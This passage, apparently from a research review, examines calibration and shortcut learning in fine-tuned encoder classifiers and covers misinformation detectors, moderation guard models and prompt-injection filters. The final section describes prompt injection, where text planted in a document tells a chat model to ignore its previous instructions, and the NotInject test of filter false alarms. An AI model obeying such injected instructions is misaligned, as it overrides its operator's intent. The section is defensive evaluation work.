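This limit is too loose to rule out overconfidence. If the weights for two labels differ by only 0.01 on average, the sum is 7.68, which allows a confidence of 99.95%. We can therefore only find out how confident BERT is on unfamiliar text by measuring it.

### The loss keeps falling after every label is right

The cross-entropy loss also pushes confidence up on familiar text. Suppose a three-label classifier gives a training example logits of 4 for the correct label and 0 for each of the others. The softmax gives the correct label

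$$\frac{e^4}{e^4 + 1 + 1} = 0.965$$

When a classifier gives the correct label a probability of 96.5%, the classification is already right, but the cross-entropy loss is still 0.036, and training can lower it by raising the correct logit. The gradient on that logit is proportional to the missing probability, here 3.5%, and never quite reaches zero. If every training example is classified correctly, doubling all the logits lowers the loss on every example without changing any predicted label.

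The effect can be the opposite on new texts. The table shows a simplified example with invented figures, in which the classifier gives every text one logit of the size shown and two of zero. It labels all the training texts correctly, but only 90% of the test texts.

| Largest logit | Confidence | Training loss | Test loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.89 | 90.0% | 0.105 | 0.394 | 90% |
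| 4 | 96.5% | 0.036 | 0.436 | 90% |
| 8 | 99.9% | 0.0007 | 0.801 | 90% |

As the logits grow, the training loss falls almost to zero while the test loss doubles. Accuracy does not change, so a developer who watches only accuracy will not notice the rise in test loss.

Guo and colleagues proposed this explanation in the paper that made overconfidence a common concern. A 2005 study had found that the small neural networks of its day were usually well calibrated on two-label tasks. Guo and colleagues compared old and new designs on photographs in 100 categories. A five-layer network of a 1998 design had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.9%, while a more accurate 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5%. In a variant of the larger network, with an ECE of 12.7%, the test error fell from 29% to 27% during a part of training when the test loss was rising, so choosing the most accurate version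 meant accepting poorer probabilities.

Guo and colleagues also tested four text classifiers, all with designs older than BERT, and found ECEs between 0.9% and 8.0%. In the image experiments, ECE rose as networks got deeper or wider and fell when training penalized large weights more strongly. The penalty's effect fits the explanation, since smaller weights tend to produce smaller logits, but Guo and colleagues did not claim to have established the cause.

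### Confidence during fine-tuning

The same pattern appears in pre-trained language models. *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) tracked RoBERTa and T5 as they learned four classification tasks. Early in fine-tuning, accuracy and confidence both rose, and ECE went up or down depending on which rose faster. Later, accuracy levelled off while confidence kept rising on both right and wrong answers. Larger models and pre-training could likewise lower ECE while accuracy still had room to improve, but once accuracy had levelled off, they raised only confidence.

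The table shows RoBERTa's results in a further experiment, on test data of the same kind as the training data. All figures are percentages.

| Task | Accuracy | Average confidence | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (MNLI) | 85.9 | 96.2 | 97.6 | 87.4 |
| Sentiment of food reviews | 90.9 | 98.2 | 98.9 | 90.8 |
| Toxic comments | 86.9 | 98.2 | 98.9 | 92.9 |

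A perfectly calibrated classifier can still be highly confident when it is wrong. If 100 predictions each have 90% confidence and 90 are right, the ten mistakes also have 90% confidence. Chen and colleagues therefore go too far in treating high confidence on wrong answers as a calibration error in its own right. After a correction known as temperature scaling, the MNLI classifier's expected calibration error (ECE) was only 0.9%, but its confidence on wrong answers still averaged 71.8%. The gap of 7 to 11 points between average confidence and accuracy is better evidence of overconfidence.

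These results seem to conflict with Desai and Durrett's *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (2020), which found that fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa were calibrated on data like their training data without correction. Chen and colleagues reply that a low ECE may reflect high accuracy. A classifier that is always nearly 100% confident has an ECE about equal to its error rate, so it looks well calibrated on an easy task. Kamsteeg and colleagues' RoBERTa models fit this account. They gave nearly all pairs probabilities close to 0 or 1, and their ECE was about 0.004 on the easiest datasets but 0.055 on the one where they made the most mistakes. The training methods also matter. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned their models to fill in a missing word that stood for the label, instead of adding a new linear layer, and in the tracking experiments they kept training well after accuracy had levelled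 off.

Results from a newer encoder show how much the length of training can matter. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) fine-tuned Laya, a decision model built on ModernBERT-large, on small sets of support-desk messages that a language model had written and labelled. They tested it on 1,065 other messages from the same source.

| Training messages | Passes through the data | Accuracy | ECE |
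|---|---|---|---|
| 143 | 4 | 74.3% | 6.7% |
| 143 | 54 | 76.2% | 20.6% |
| 564 | 4 | 78.7% | 5.3% |
| 564 | 20 | 80.6% | 13.1% |

The extra passes more than doubled the ECE in both cases, while the gains in accuracy were small enough that they could be due to chance. The ECE rose even though Laya's training program includes steps meant to improve calibration, but one of those steps relies on a tenth of the training messages, which is only 14 messages in the smaller set. Khan and Misri ran each of the longer trainings only once, and a second four-pass run with 564 messages reached 80.9% accuracy, slightly more than the 20-pass run.

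Evidence from text generation is more mixed. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) reports that, across 216 combinations of model, task and confidence measure, fine-tuning made confidence a worse guide to output quality in 112 and a better one in 104. From one pass to the next, confidence rose for between 51% and 68% of outputs, often without any gain in quality.

Fine-tuning can also leave a model very well calibrated. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned to predict users' next "likes". It was right 75.8% of the time, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.56%. Its confidence averaged 78.3% when it was right and 66.2% when it was wrong.

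### When cross-entropy gives calibrated probabilities

Such results are possible because cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets the lowest expected loss by reporting the true probabilities. Suppose that, among texts a classifier cannot tell apart, a share $q_k$ has label $k$. If the classifier gives each label a probability $p_k$, its expected loss on these texts is

$$-\sum_k q_k \log p_k$$

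which is lowest when $p_k = q_k$ for every label. In the table of invented logits, the lowest test loss accordingly occurs at 90% confidence, which equals the accuracy. The squared error behind the Brier score has the same property. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that either loss therefore guarantees perfect calibration at its minimum, given infinite data.

With unlimited data, the same text would appear many times, and its labels would vary wherever people disagree. In a real training set, most texts appear once, with one label, so the observed share of that label is 100%. A model with 110 million parameters can come close to reproducing that share for each text separately. Minimising the loss still means matching the label frequencies in the training data, but those frequencies are a poor estimate of the ones for new texts. Stopping training early or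 penalising large weights can limit this memorisation.

Fine-tuning may also make a model overconfident by overwriting what it learned in pre-training. According to *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps* (2023), pre-trained models are well calibrated when they predict masked words, even in unfamiliar kinds of text, but this overwriting makes fine-tuned classifiers lose that calibration. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) similarly suggests that fine-tuning makes a model's internal features less diverse. Long training could cause both forgetting and memorisation, so experiments that vary only the length of training cannot separate their effects.

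Wrong labels in the training data can also make a classifier underconfident. Khan and Misri replaced about 40% of the labels in their full set of 2,818 messages with random wrong ones. On correctly labelled test messages, Laya was right 78.1% of the time, but its confidence averaged only 53.8%. If the test labels had contained as many random errors, its accuracy would have been roughly 50%, so its confidence was close to right for the data it had learned from. Part of the effect may come from the program's calibration step, which used the same faulty labels.

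With only 10% of the labels replaced, ECE fell slightly, from 7.0% to 6.4%, but average confidence went from 6.6 points above accuracy to 4.6 points below it. ECE doesn't reflect this reversal because it ignores the direction of each gap between confidence and accuracy.

A classifier that relies on a shortcut can give wrong labels a high probability even if its probabilities match the training frequencies perfectly. For example, a classifier that detects only complete word overlap would label every MNLI pair with complete overlap "entailment" with 89% confidence, because 89% of those training pairs are entailments. It would be perfectly calibrated on those pairs, but it would also give the wrong label with 89% confidence to every one that isn't an entailment. On new data, the 89% is correct only if about nine in ten of the pairs with complete overlap are entailments.

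## What happens to the confidence when the data change?

Suppose the customer-service classifier has two equally common labels, "billing" and "technical support", and its only rule is to answer "billing" when a message contains the word "subscription". In the training messages, this rule gives the right label 90% of the time, whether or not the word appears. Cross-entropy rewards a model for reporting true frequencies, so training leads the classifier to give every answer a confidence of 0.9. On new messages of the same kind it is right 90% of the time, and its expected calibration error (ECE) is

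$$|0.9 - 0.9| = 0$$

Then the firm starts selling equipment, customers change their vocabulary, and the rule is right only 30% of the time. The classifier still reports 0.9, because the presence or absence of one word is all it uses. Its ECE is now

$$|0.3 - 0.9| = 0.6$$

A second classifier might work out what each customer wants. It would also be right 90% of the time and report 0.9 confidence, but its accuracy would stay at 90% after the change. On the old messages, both classifiers would have the same accuracy, an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.09. No summary of their labels and confidence on familiar data would differ between them, so good calibration on that data is not evidence that a classifier has learned the task.

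The models that graded mathematics solutions came close to this extreme when the users' opinions were reversed, but those models were decoders, and the researchers had added the cue deliberately.

### A good rule can lose its calibration too

A rise in ECE on new data does not prove that a classifier relies on a shortcut. Confidence also goes wrong when one label simply becomes rarer. If the messages within each label stay the same and only the proportions change, the correct odds are

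$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\text{new ratio of the labels}}{\text{old ratio of the labels}}$$

Suppose half the training messages were about billing, and a well-calibrated classifier gives a message an 80% chance of being about billing, which is odds of 4 to 1. If billing messages now make up 10% of the total, the ratio of billing messages to other messages has fallen from 1 to 1/9. The correct odds are therefore 4 to 9, or a 31% chance, but the classifier still gives 80%.

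*Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) tested this kind of change on DeBERTa-v3-large and Jev by resampling test sets to change the label frequencies. On three datasets, the random seed used to fine-tune the encoder affected how much more one model's ECE worsened than the other's, but not which model's worsened more. Copies of an encoder can therefore differ in how well calibrated they remain when the data change, much as copies of BERT differed on HANS.

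### New sources of text

Desai and Durrett fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on three tasks and tested each model on data like its training data and on a second dataset for the same task. In the first task, models trained on SNLI's photograph captions labelled MNLI pairs. In the second, models trained to recognise Quora questions with the same meaning matched posts on Twitter. In the third, models picked the most plausible of four continuations of a sentence, and the second dataset was HellaSWAG, which exploits the statistical biases of pre-trained models. The table also includes DA and ESIM, two older models without comparable pre-training. All figures are percentages, averaged over five runs.

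| Task | Model | Accuracy, familiar data | Accuracy, new data | ECE, familiar data | ECE, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (SNLI, then MNLI) | DA | 84.6 | 57.1 | 1.0 | 8.8 |
| | ESIM | 88.3 | 60.9 | 1.3 | 12.8 |
| | BERT | 90.0 | 73.5 | 2.5 | 7.0 |
| | RoBERTa | 91.2 | 78.8 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| Same meaning (Quora, then Twitter) | DA | 85.9 | 83.4 | 3.4 | 9.8 |
| | ESIM | 87.8 | 84.0 | 3.7 | 8.4 |
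| | BERT | 90.3 | 87.6 | 2.7 | 8.5 |
| | RoBERTa | 91.1 | 86.7 | 2.3 | 9.6 |
| Continuations (SWAG, then HellaSWAG) | DA | 46.8 | 32.5 | 6.0 | 40.4 |
| | ESIM | 52.1 | 32.1 | 7.0 | 19.6 |
| | BERT | 79.4 | 34.5 | 2.5 | 12.6 |
| | RoBERTa | 82.5 | 41.7 | 1.8 | 11.9 |

ECE rose in every row, by a factor of between two and seven for BERT and RoBERTa. On the inference task, the two older models had the lowest ECE on SNLI and the highest on MNLI. DA had the lowest on SNLI, so anyone choosing a model by its calibration on familiar data would have picked it, but its ECE on MNLI was more than twice RoBERTa's.

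The encoders, however, did much better than the cue-only classifier. Average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so we can use the table to put bounds on BERT's average confidence. It was at least 76.9% on the familiar continuations and at most 47.1% on HellaSWAG. BERT's confidence therefore fell by at least about 30 points on the harder data, where its accuracy fell by 45, but it didn't fall enough.

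The loss of accuracy can understate the effect of a change in data. On the Twitter data, BERT lost less than three points of accuracy, but its ECE tripled, and RoBERTa ended up slightly worse calibrated than ESIM.

Model size has a similar effect to pre-training. *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) compared encoders on three tasks and found that large versions were better calibrated than base versions on new kinds of data. On familiar data the large versions were slightly worse, with one exception, so the ranking on familiar data was again a poor predictor of the ranking on new data.

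### The case for pre-trained encoders

The best-known evidence in the encoders' favour concerns accuracy. *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) tested pre-trained encoders and older models on seven datasets, with realistic changes of topic, style or source between training and testing. One test used two collections of film reviews, SST-2 (short extracts from professional critics) and IMDb (full-length reviews by members of the public). Selected accuracies, in per cent, are below.

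| Model | Trained on SST-2, tested on SST-2 | Trained on SST-2, tested on IMDb | Trained on IMDb, tested on IMDb | Trained on IMDb, tested on SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words (ignores word order) | 80.6 | 73.9 | 85.9 | 78.3 |
| Recurrent network | 87.5 | 78.0 | 89.9 | 63.7 |
| Convolutional network | 85.3 | 81.0 | 91.0 | 83.0 |
| BERT-base | 91.9 | 87.5 | 91.8 | 87.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 95.6 | 92.8 | 94.3 | 91.0 |

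The recurrent network trained on IMDb did nearly as well as BERT on familiar reviews but lost 26 points on the critics' extracts, where BERT lost four. From SST-2 to IMDb, however, BERT and the convolutional network both lost about four points, and BERT did better on IMDb because it had scored higher on SST-2. Larger versions of BERT did not lose less than smaller ones.

Some changes in the data barely affected accuracy. After training on MNLI's telephone conversations, RoBERTa scored 89.6% on other telephone conversations, 90.0% on letters and 89.4% on face-to-face conversations. This is encouraging for a firm whose customers switch from calling to writing, but it is weak evidence against shortcuts. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for every genre under much the same instructions, so their writing habits carry over from one genre to another. Even fastText, which was given only the hypothesis,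 did almost as well on MNLI's new genres as on the familiar ones.

Calibration can even improve in a new genre. Hossain, Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *UAT-LITE*, report that BERT-base had an ECE of 8.1% on the MNLI genres it was trained on and 5.6% on the new ones. Accuracy was three points higher on the new genres, so the same classifier was less overconfident on them.

Errors in the data may reduce the advantage of pre-training. In *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022) exposed ten models to noisy data and found that the pre-trained ones were less robust than the older ones.

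### Data chosen to break the shortcut

In all these tests, many cues from the training data probably still worked, but challenge sets are designed to make such cues unhelpful. A classifier that used only word overlap would label every HANS pair "entailment" with 89% confidence, because 89% of MNLI pairs with such overlap are entailments. Only half of the HANS pairs are entailments, so its accuracy would be 50% and its ECE would be 39%.

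Hossain and colleagues measured 31% for BERT-base. They also recorded how often the classifier's confidence was at least 90%, and how often those predictions were correct. Besides HANS, they used SNLI and ANLI. ANLI, like HANS, is an inference test designed to defeat common shortcuts. All figures are percentages.

| Test data | Accuracy | ECE | Predictions with at least 90% confidence | Accuracy of those predictions |
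|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, familiar genres | 71.6 | 8.1 | 38.6 | 88.2 |
| SNLI | 68.1 | 6.8 | 25.8 | 90.1 |
| HANS | 48.1 | 30.9 | 22.1 | 48.3 |
| ANLI | 31.1 | 42.1 | 20.5 | 26.7 |

The manager who forwards any answer with confidence above 90% without a human check would do fairly well on MNLI and SNLI, where about nine in ten of the forwarded answers are right. The confident answers are no more accurate than the rest on HANS, and they are less accurate on ANLI, where the manager would do better to forward a random sample.

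The classifier in this experiment scored 72% on MNLI, while BERT-base usually scores about 84%, so the exact figures may not hold for a fully trained copy. The direction of the result agrees with other work, though. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019) varied the probability threshold for BERT to label a HANS pair "entailment" and found it overconfident in that label. The problem also affects models other than encoders. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) measured an ECE of 37.8% on HANS for a generative model that wrote its answers in a structured format, but only 3.0% to 8.7% for decision models with at least 4 billion parameters.

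An ECE of 31% on HANS shows that high confidence does not guard against error on pairs like those in the dataset. Such pairs are rare in ordinary text, so the figure does not predict the ECE there.

### Text from the wrong subject, and text with no meaning

When a text doesn't belong to the task, the best a classifier can do is report low confidence. To test whether this happens, Hendrycks and colleagues took sentiment classifiers trained on SST-2 and gave them text from five unrelated sources, including newsgroup posts, picture captions and sentences from a translation dataset. They flagged every text with confidence below a threshold, chosen to catch 95% of the unrelated texts, and counted how many film reviews it also flagged.

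With BERT-base, 33% of the genuine reviews set off false alarms on average, compared with 43% for RoBERTa, 88% for the bag-of-words model and 92% for a recurrent network. A random alarm would have a rate of 95%, so the older models' confidence was nearly useless for this purpose, while BERT's was helpful. Even with BERT, a firm that wanted to catch nearly all stray messages this way would also have to check a third of its ordinary ones. RoBERTa classified text more accurately than BERT but raised more false alarms, mainly because of the captions and the translation data, where its false alarm rates exceeded 60%.

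Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on five datasets and then altered the test examples in nine ways that destroyed their meaning, such as putting the words in alphabetical order, shuffling them, or repeating one important word in place of less important ones. When an example was a pair of sentences, they altered only one. In one MNLI pair, the hypothesis "Making certain distinctions is imperative in looking back on the past" became "back certain distinctions imperative in is looking making on past the". RoBERTa labelled the pair "entailment" both times, with 99% confidence before the change and 97% after.

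This example was typical. Sorting the words of the hypothesis left the label unchanged in 79% of MNLI pairs, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. Average confidence barely changed, as the following percentages show.

| Dataset | Accuracy on normal text | Confidence on normal text | Confidence on altered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (MNLI) | 87.3 | 98.3 | 94.6 |
| Inference (SNLI) | 90.9 | 98.4 | 92.5 |
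| Same meaning (Quora) | 90.7 | 98.9 | 98.8 |
| Same meaning (news sentences) | 89.5 | 98.4 | 97.8 |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 94.0 | 99.8 | 99.1 |

Gupta and colleagues tested whether people can still work out what the altered text meant by telling crowd workers to reconstruct it as best they could. On MNLI, the workers gave the correct label for 77% of the normal pairs but only 35% of the altered ones, which is close to chance. The 35% covers all nine kinds of damage, including some that delete half the words, so readers may do better on sentences that are merely out of order. Keeping the label for those sentences may therefore be reasonable, but the workers' results don't justify confidence above 90%.

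These results are compatible with the more favourable ones from Hendrycks and colleagues, because an alarm based on confidence depends only on the order of the values. If genuine reviews get 99.8% and stray text gets 99.1%, a carefully chosen threshold may separate many of them, but an ordinary threshold such as 90% will not. The altered reviews averaged 99.1%, so fewer than one in ten can have had a confidence below 90%. Gupta and colleagues rescaled the probabilities on MNLI and then searched for the best threshold. It caught 58% of the altered pairs and reduced accuracy on normal pairs from 87.3% to 83.4%.

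They also found a likely reason for the high confidence. A copy of RoBERTa trained only on shuffled text reached about 97% of the normal model's accuracy on normal MNLI sentences. A classifier can thus do well on this benchmark while making little use of word order, and tests on ordinary data will not penalise its confidence for that. Three standard calibration corrections lowered the ECE on MNLI from 0.11 to between 0.05 and 0.09, but the classifier kept its labels on altered text almost as often as before.

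### Does better calibration go with more shortcuts?

So far, calibration on familiar data has not shown whether a model relies on shortcuts. Bihani and Rayz (2024), in *The Reliability Paradox*, go further, claiming that models with a lower ECE tend to rely more on shortcuts. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa, ALBERT and the encoder-decoder model BART on eight classification tasks.

To detect shortcuts, they combined two measures. For each prediction, a method called integrated gradients estimated how much each token had contributed, and they kept the top three. They also scored how strongly each word $w$ goes with each label $y$ in the data:

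$$\mathrm{LMI}(w, y) = p(w, y)\,\log\frac{p(y \mid w)}{p(y)}$$

This local mutual information is high for words that are both frequent and typical of one label. Bihani and Rayz counted a prediction as shortcut-based if the top three tokens were also among the top 5% of words for the predicted label. The share of such predictions ranged from 51% for ALBERT on judging whether sentences are grammatical to 97% for BERT on sorting questions and news stories.

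This procedure finds informative and influential words, which are not necessarily spurious. Bihani and Rayz's examples of shortcuts include "awesome" in a positive text, and they concede that "President" and "Minister" can be genuine cues for world news. A classifier that read film reviews properly would still depend on words like "awesome" and score high on this measure. Some of the predictions they flag do look like real shortcuts. One model labelled a story about American relations with "oil-rich Venezuela" as business news, apparently because of the word "oil". But the overall percentages mix such cases with sound decisions. On the news task, all five models had a shortcut share above 90% and an ECE of 0.01, which could simply mean that topic words are good evidence of topic.

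Separately, the paper's ECE of 0.44 for BERT on SST-2 is hard to reconcile with its F1. The trade-off score is F1 divided by the shortcut share, so multiplying the two gives an F1 of about 0.92. F1 combines precision and recall, and on balanced data like these it is close to accuracy. With two labels, the probability of the chosen one is never below 0.5, so BERT's ECE could be at most 1 − 0.92 = 0.08 if it was overconfident throughout, or 0.92 − 0.5 = 0.42 if it was underconfident throughout. To reach 0.44, it would have to give many right answers a confidence near 50% and wrong answers a much higher one. Other teams' results are very different. Hossain and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.053 for BERT on SST-2, and RoBERTa in the word-salad experiment was right 94.0% of the time at an average confidence of 99.8%.

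One possible explanation is that Bihani and Rayz used the probability of the "positive" label instead of the chosen label. This is an inference, because their paper doesn't specify which probability they used for two-label tasks. Kamsteeg and colleagues note that confidence in such tasks generally means the probability of the positive class, but one must then compare it with the share of texts that are positive. Comparing it with accuracy, as the formula in *The Reliability Paradox* does, makes a confident "negative" look like a large error.

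Suppose a classifier labels half the texts positive, is right with probability $a$ in each half, and always gives its chosen label a probability $c$. The positive label then gets $c$ in one half and $1-c$ in the other, and the mistaken calculation gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,|a - c| + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|a - (1 - c)|$$

With $a$ = 0.92 and an assumed $c$ of 0.94, the result is 0.01 + 0.43 = 0.44, which matches the reported figure. The correct ECE would be 0.02.

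This mistake would also make more accurate classifiers look worse calibrated. The reported figures are consistent with this on two of the four two-label tasks. On SST-2, ECE never falls as F1 rises, and it goes from 0.44 for ALBERT to 0.47 for DeBERTa. On irony detection, it rises with F1 from 0.14 to 0.35. The trade-off score has F1 in its numerator, so high scores would then go with high ECE whatever the models had learned. Bihani and Rayz base their paradox on that association.

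The tasks with more than two labels avoid this ambiguity, and they offer little support for the paradox. In sorting questions by type, BERT had the largest shortcut share (97%) and by far the highest ECE (0.39). The models' shortcut shares and ECEs follow no consistent pattern on the emotion and sentiment of tweets, and all the ECEs on news are 0.01. With only five models per task, a weak relationship in either direction could easily be due to chance.

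## Do classifiers in practical use show the same failures?

Companies and researchers also fine-tune classifiers to detect misinformation, moderate comments and screen text sent to a chat model. These classifiers have the same weaknesses as those trained on inference pairs. A confident mistake can hide a genuine article or block a harmless request.

### Misinformation: recognising the publisher

Judging whether a news report is true usually takes evidence from outside the text. Yet classifiers that see only the text routinely score above 98% on ISOT, a popular dataset also known as "Fake and Real News". Verma (2026) investigated why in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*. The 21,417 genuine articles all come from Reuters, and the 23,481 fake ones come from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged, so a classifier can do well by recognising the publisher.

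Verma's simplest probe works like the hypothesis-only tests in NLI. A linear model that saw only each article's subject heading, such as "worldnews" or "left-news", labelled every test article correctly, because no heading occurs in both the genuine and the fake articles. The article text also contains strong cues, such as the tag "(Reuters)", which appears in 99.2% of the genuine articles and 0.04% of the fakes. In an ordinary random split, 19% of the test articles also occur word for word in the training data.

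Without the headings, the linear model had an F1 of 0.994, and removing the tags and duplicates only lowered it to 0.981. Verma then deleted the 1,000 words with the largest weights, including "said", "image" and the names of weekdays, and F1 was still 0.926. The remaining cue is the difference in style between agency reports and web posts, which involves too many words for a filter to remove.

Verma next trained models on some subject headings and tested them on others, so the genuine articles changed from political news in training to world news in testing. The share of fakes also fell, from 46% to 12%. Because F1 depends on that share, Verma also recalculated it with the original proportions. The table compares the F1 scores of the best linear model and DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT.

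| Test articles | Linear model | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.991 | 0.999 |
| Later dates than in training | 0.977 | 0.992 |
| New subject headings | 0.807 | 0.259 |
| New subject headings, original share of fakes | 0.943 | 0.689 |

DistilBERT did better than the other model on familiar headings but much worse than it on new headings, where DistilBERT labelled about 77% of the genuine articles as fake. Four further training runs gave similar results. With the best possible threshold, its F1 would have been 0.80, so it still ranked most fakes above most genuine articles, but it scored the genuine ones far too high.

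Verma concludes that DistilBERT exploited the publisher's style more efficiently than the linear model did. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the genuine test articles also came from Reuters, and a model that recognised Reuters' general style would have accepted them. DistilBERT more likely learned something narrower, such as how Reuters covers American politics.

Finally, Verma tested the ISOT models on LIAR, a set of short political statements checked by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The models' AUROC was between 0.54 and 0.57, and random guessing gives 0.5. They were also less accurate than a classifier that always answers "real" would have been. LIAR statements average 18 words and ISOT articles about 415, so the change of format may explain part of the failure.

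### Moving a classifier between datasets

In *When Benchmarks Mislead*, Haroon (2026) ran more such transfers with XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual version of RoBERTa. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Training data | Accuracy on the same dataset | Accuracy on another dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Ax-to-Grind (Urdu news) | 92.9 | 50.1 (Notri-Fact) |
| Notri-Fact (Urdu news) | 95.3 | 77.3 (Ax-to-Grind) |
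| WELFake (English news) | 98.8 | 50.0 (ISOT) |
| ISOT (English news) | 100.0 | 50.1 (WELFake) |
| Forum posts (sarcasm) | 78.7 | 64.0 (tweets) |

Each dataset has roughly equal numbers of the two labels, so 50% is no better than guessing. In the first row, the model labelled 99.7% of the Notri-Fact articles as fake. Haroon reports a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two labels) of 0.005 for this test, but that figure fits the F1 score for the "real" label alone. The average would be about 0.34.

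Haroon attributes this collapse to length. In Ax-to-Grind, fake articles average 117 words and genuine ones 35, whereas both kinds average 160 to 170 words in Notri-Fact. A model that had learned "long means fake" would label nearly all of Notri-Fact as fake, as this one did. But when Haroon cut every Ax-to-Grind article to 50 words and retrained the model, its accuracy on that dataset fell by only 0.7 points. The model must have used other cues or the remaining length difference, since many genuine articles are shorter than 50 words. Haroon did not try the retrained model on Notri-Fact, which would have been a more direct test.

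The sarcasm classifier generalized better. After training on forum posts, it classified 64.0% of tweets correctly, not far below the 68.5% of a model trained on tweets. Haroon's paper reports in one place that a model trained on tweets collapsed to a single label when tested on forum posts, and in another that a technical error prevented this test, so the reported collapse is not usable evidence.

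### Planting a cue and reversing it

Datasets differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which cue failed. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) therefore added the cues themselves in *Truth over Tricks*. They had Llama 3, a generative model, rewrite true and false texts from 16 misinformation datasets in contrasting styles. They paired one style with true texts and the other with false texts in training, then reversed the pairing in testing. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

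| Planted cue | BERT | DeBERTa | Mistral (prompted) | Llama 3 (prompted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1 | 80.2 | 53.9 | 58.8 |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 9.1 | 19.2 | 51.9 | 52.6 |
| Formal or informal tone | 8.8 | 6.7 | 54.3 | 56.4 |
| Simple or complex words | 7.0 | 6.4 | 54.3 | 56.9 |

An accuracy below 10% is far worse than guessing and means that the encoder-based detectors were mostly classifying the style. After training with the sentiment cue, the DeBERTa detector became better at labelling the sentiment of unrelated texts. The detectors' calibration worsened, and their confidence rose as their accuracy fell.

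Wan and colleagues kept the two encoders' weights fixed and trained only a small network on top, so full fine-tuning might give different figures. The generative models' results stayed steady, but these models were not trained on the altered data, so they could not have learned the cue. They were also poor detectors to begin with.

Natural cues are usually weaker than planted ones. The team also selected existing texts to reverse the usual pairing of label and sentiment between training and testing. On Pheme, a collection of Twitter rumours, DeBERTa's accuracy was 31.0%, compared with 89.7% after training on a random selection of the same size. On one of the two collections from the data-sharing site Kaggle, reversing sentiment, style, topic or predictability of wording never lowered accuracy by more than 1.4 points. The detector may have learned to use sound evidence there, or the collection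 may contain a stronger cue that the test didn't remove, as ISOT does.

### Moderation: words that sound dangerous

Researchers noticed this problem in moderation before BERT existed. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2018), Lucas Dixon and colleagues at Google studied a convolutional network that detected toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" occurred in about 3% of the toxic comments but 0.5% of all comments, so a comment containing it was six times as likely to be toxic as an average one. The network therefore gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man".

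In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Maarten Sap and colleagues reported a related bias. Classifiers trained on widely used datasets labeled tweets in African American English as offensive up to twice as often as other tweets. The bias was in the training labels, and annotators were less likely to call such a tweet offensive when the researchers told them about its dialect. Biased labels are harder to detect than a misleading word, because if the test labels have the same bias, the classifier's mistakes are scored as correct.

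Many newer moderation systems are "guard models", language models fine-tuned to generate a verdict, such as "safe" or "unsafe", on a user's prompt or a chat model's answer. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) tested several on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. The second column shows the percentage of these prompts that each model flagged. The third shows its average F1, multiplied by 100, on six other datasets that contain both safe and unsafe text.

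| Guard model (all generative) | Harmless prompts flagged | F1 on mixed datasets |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 27B | 2.0 | 35.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 5.2 | 78.1 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 6.8 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 19.8 | 82.8 |
| WildGuard 7B | 23.0 | 84.8 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 72.1 | 70.1 |

ShieldGemma had a low false-alarm rate, but its F1 was also low. The two Llama Guard models held up better, flagging few harmless prompts and doing reasonably well on the mixed datasets. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard did better on those datasets but flagged about one harmless prompt in five. They were also less well calibrated than the team's own model, LLaDA-Guard, which flagged 12.1% of the harmless prompts and had an F1 of 84.9.

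The PHTest results show that alarming words can still cause errors in moderation models, including generative ones. PHTest does not measure how models respond to identity terms or dialect, so its results cannot show whether the biases found in 2018 and 2019 persist.

### Prompt-injection filters: the word "ignore"

A prompt injection is text meant to give a chat model instructions its operator did not intend, for example in a document the model has to summarise. Some developers put a filter in front of the chat model to label each text as an attack or as harmless. Attacks often include an instruction to ignore previous instructions, so the word "ignore" is a useful cue, but it also appears in harmless questions, such as whether a programmer can ignore a warning in their code.

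In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) built a test set called NotInject from such harmless uses. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of ordinary requests, then picked out the words that ranked much higher among the attacks. A language model and three people with security expertise removed the irrelevant ones. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless prompts around the remaining words, 113 each with one, two and three trigger words, and the team checked them all by hand.

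Four open filters, all fine-tuned encoders, each labelled fewer than 60% of these prompts correctly. Every prompt in the set is harmless, so each filter raised false alarms on more than 40% of them. Li and Liu describe this accuracy as close to random guessing, but a filter that never raised an alarm would score 100%. Llama Guard 3, which is generative, and Lakera Guard, a commercial filter, did much better on NotInject but missed more real attacks.

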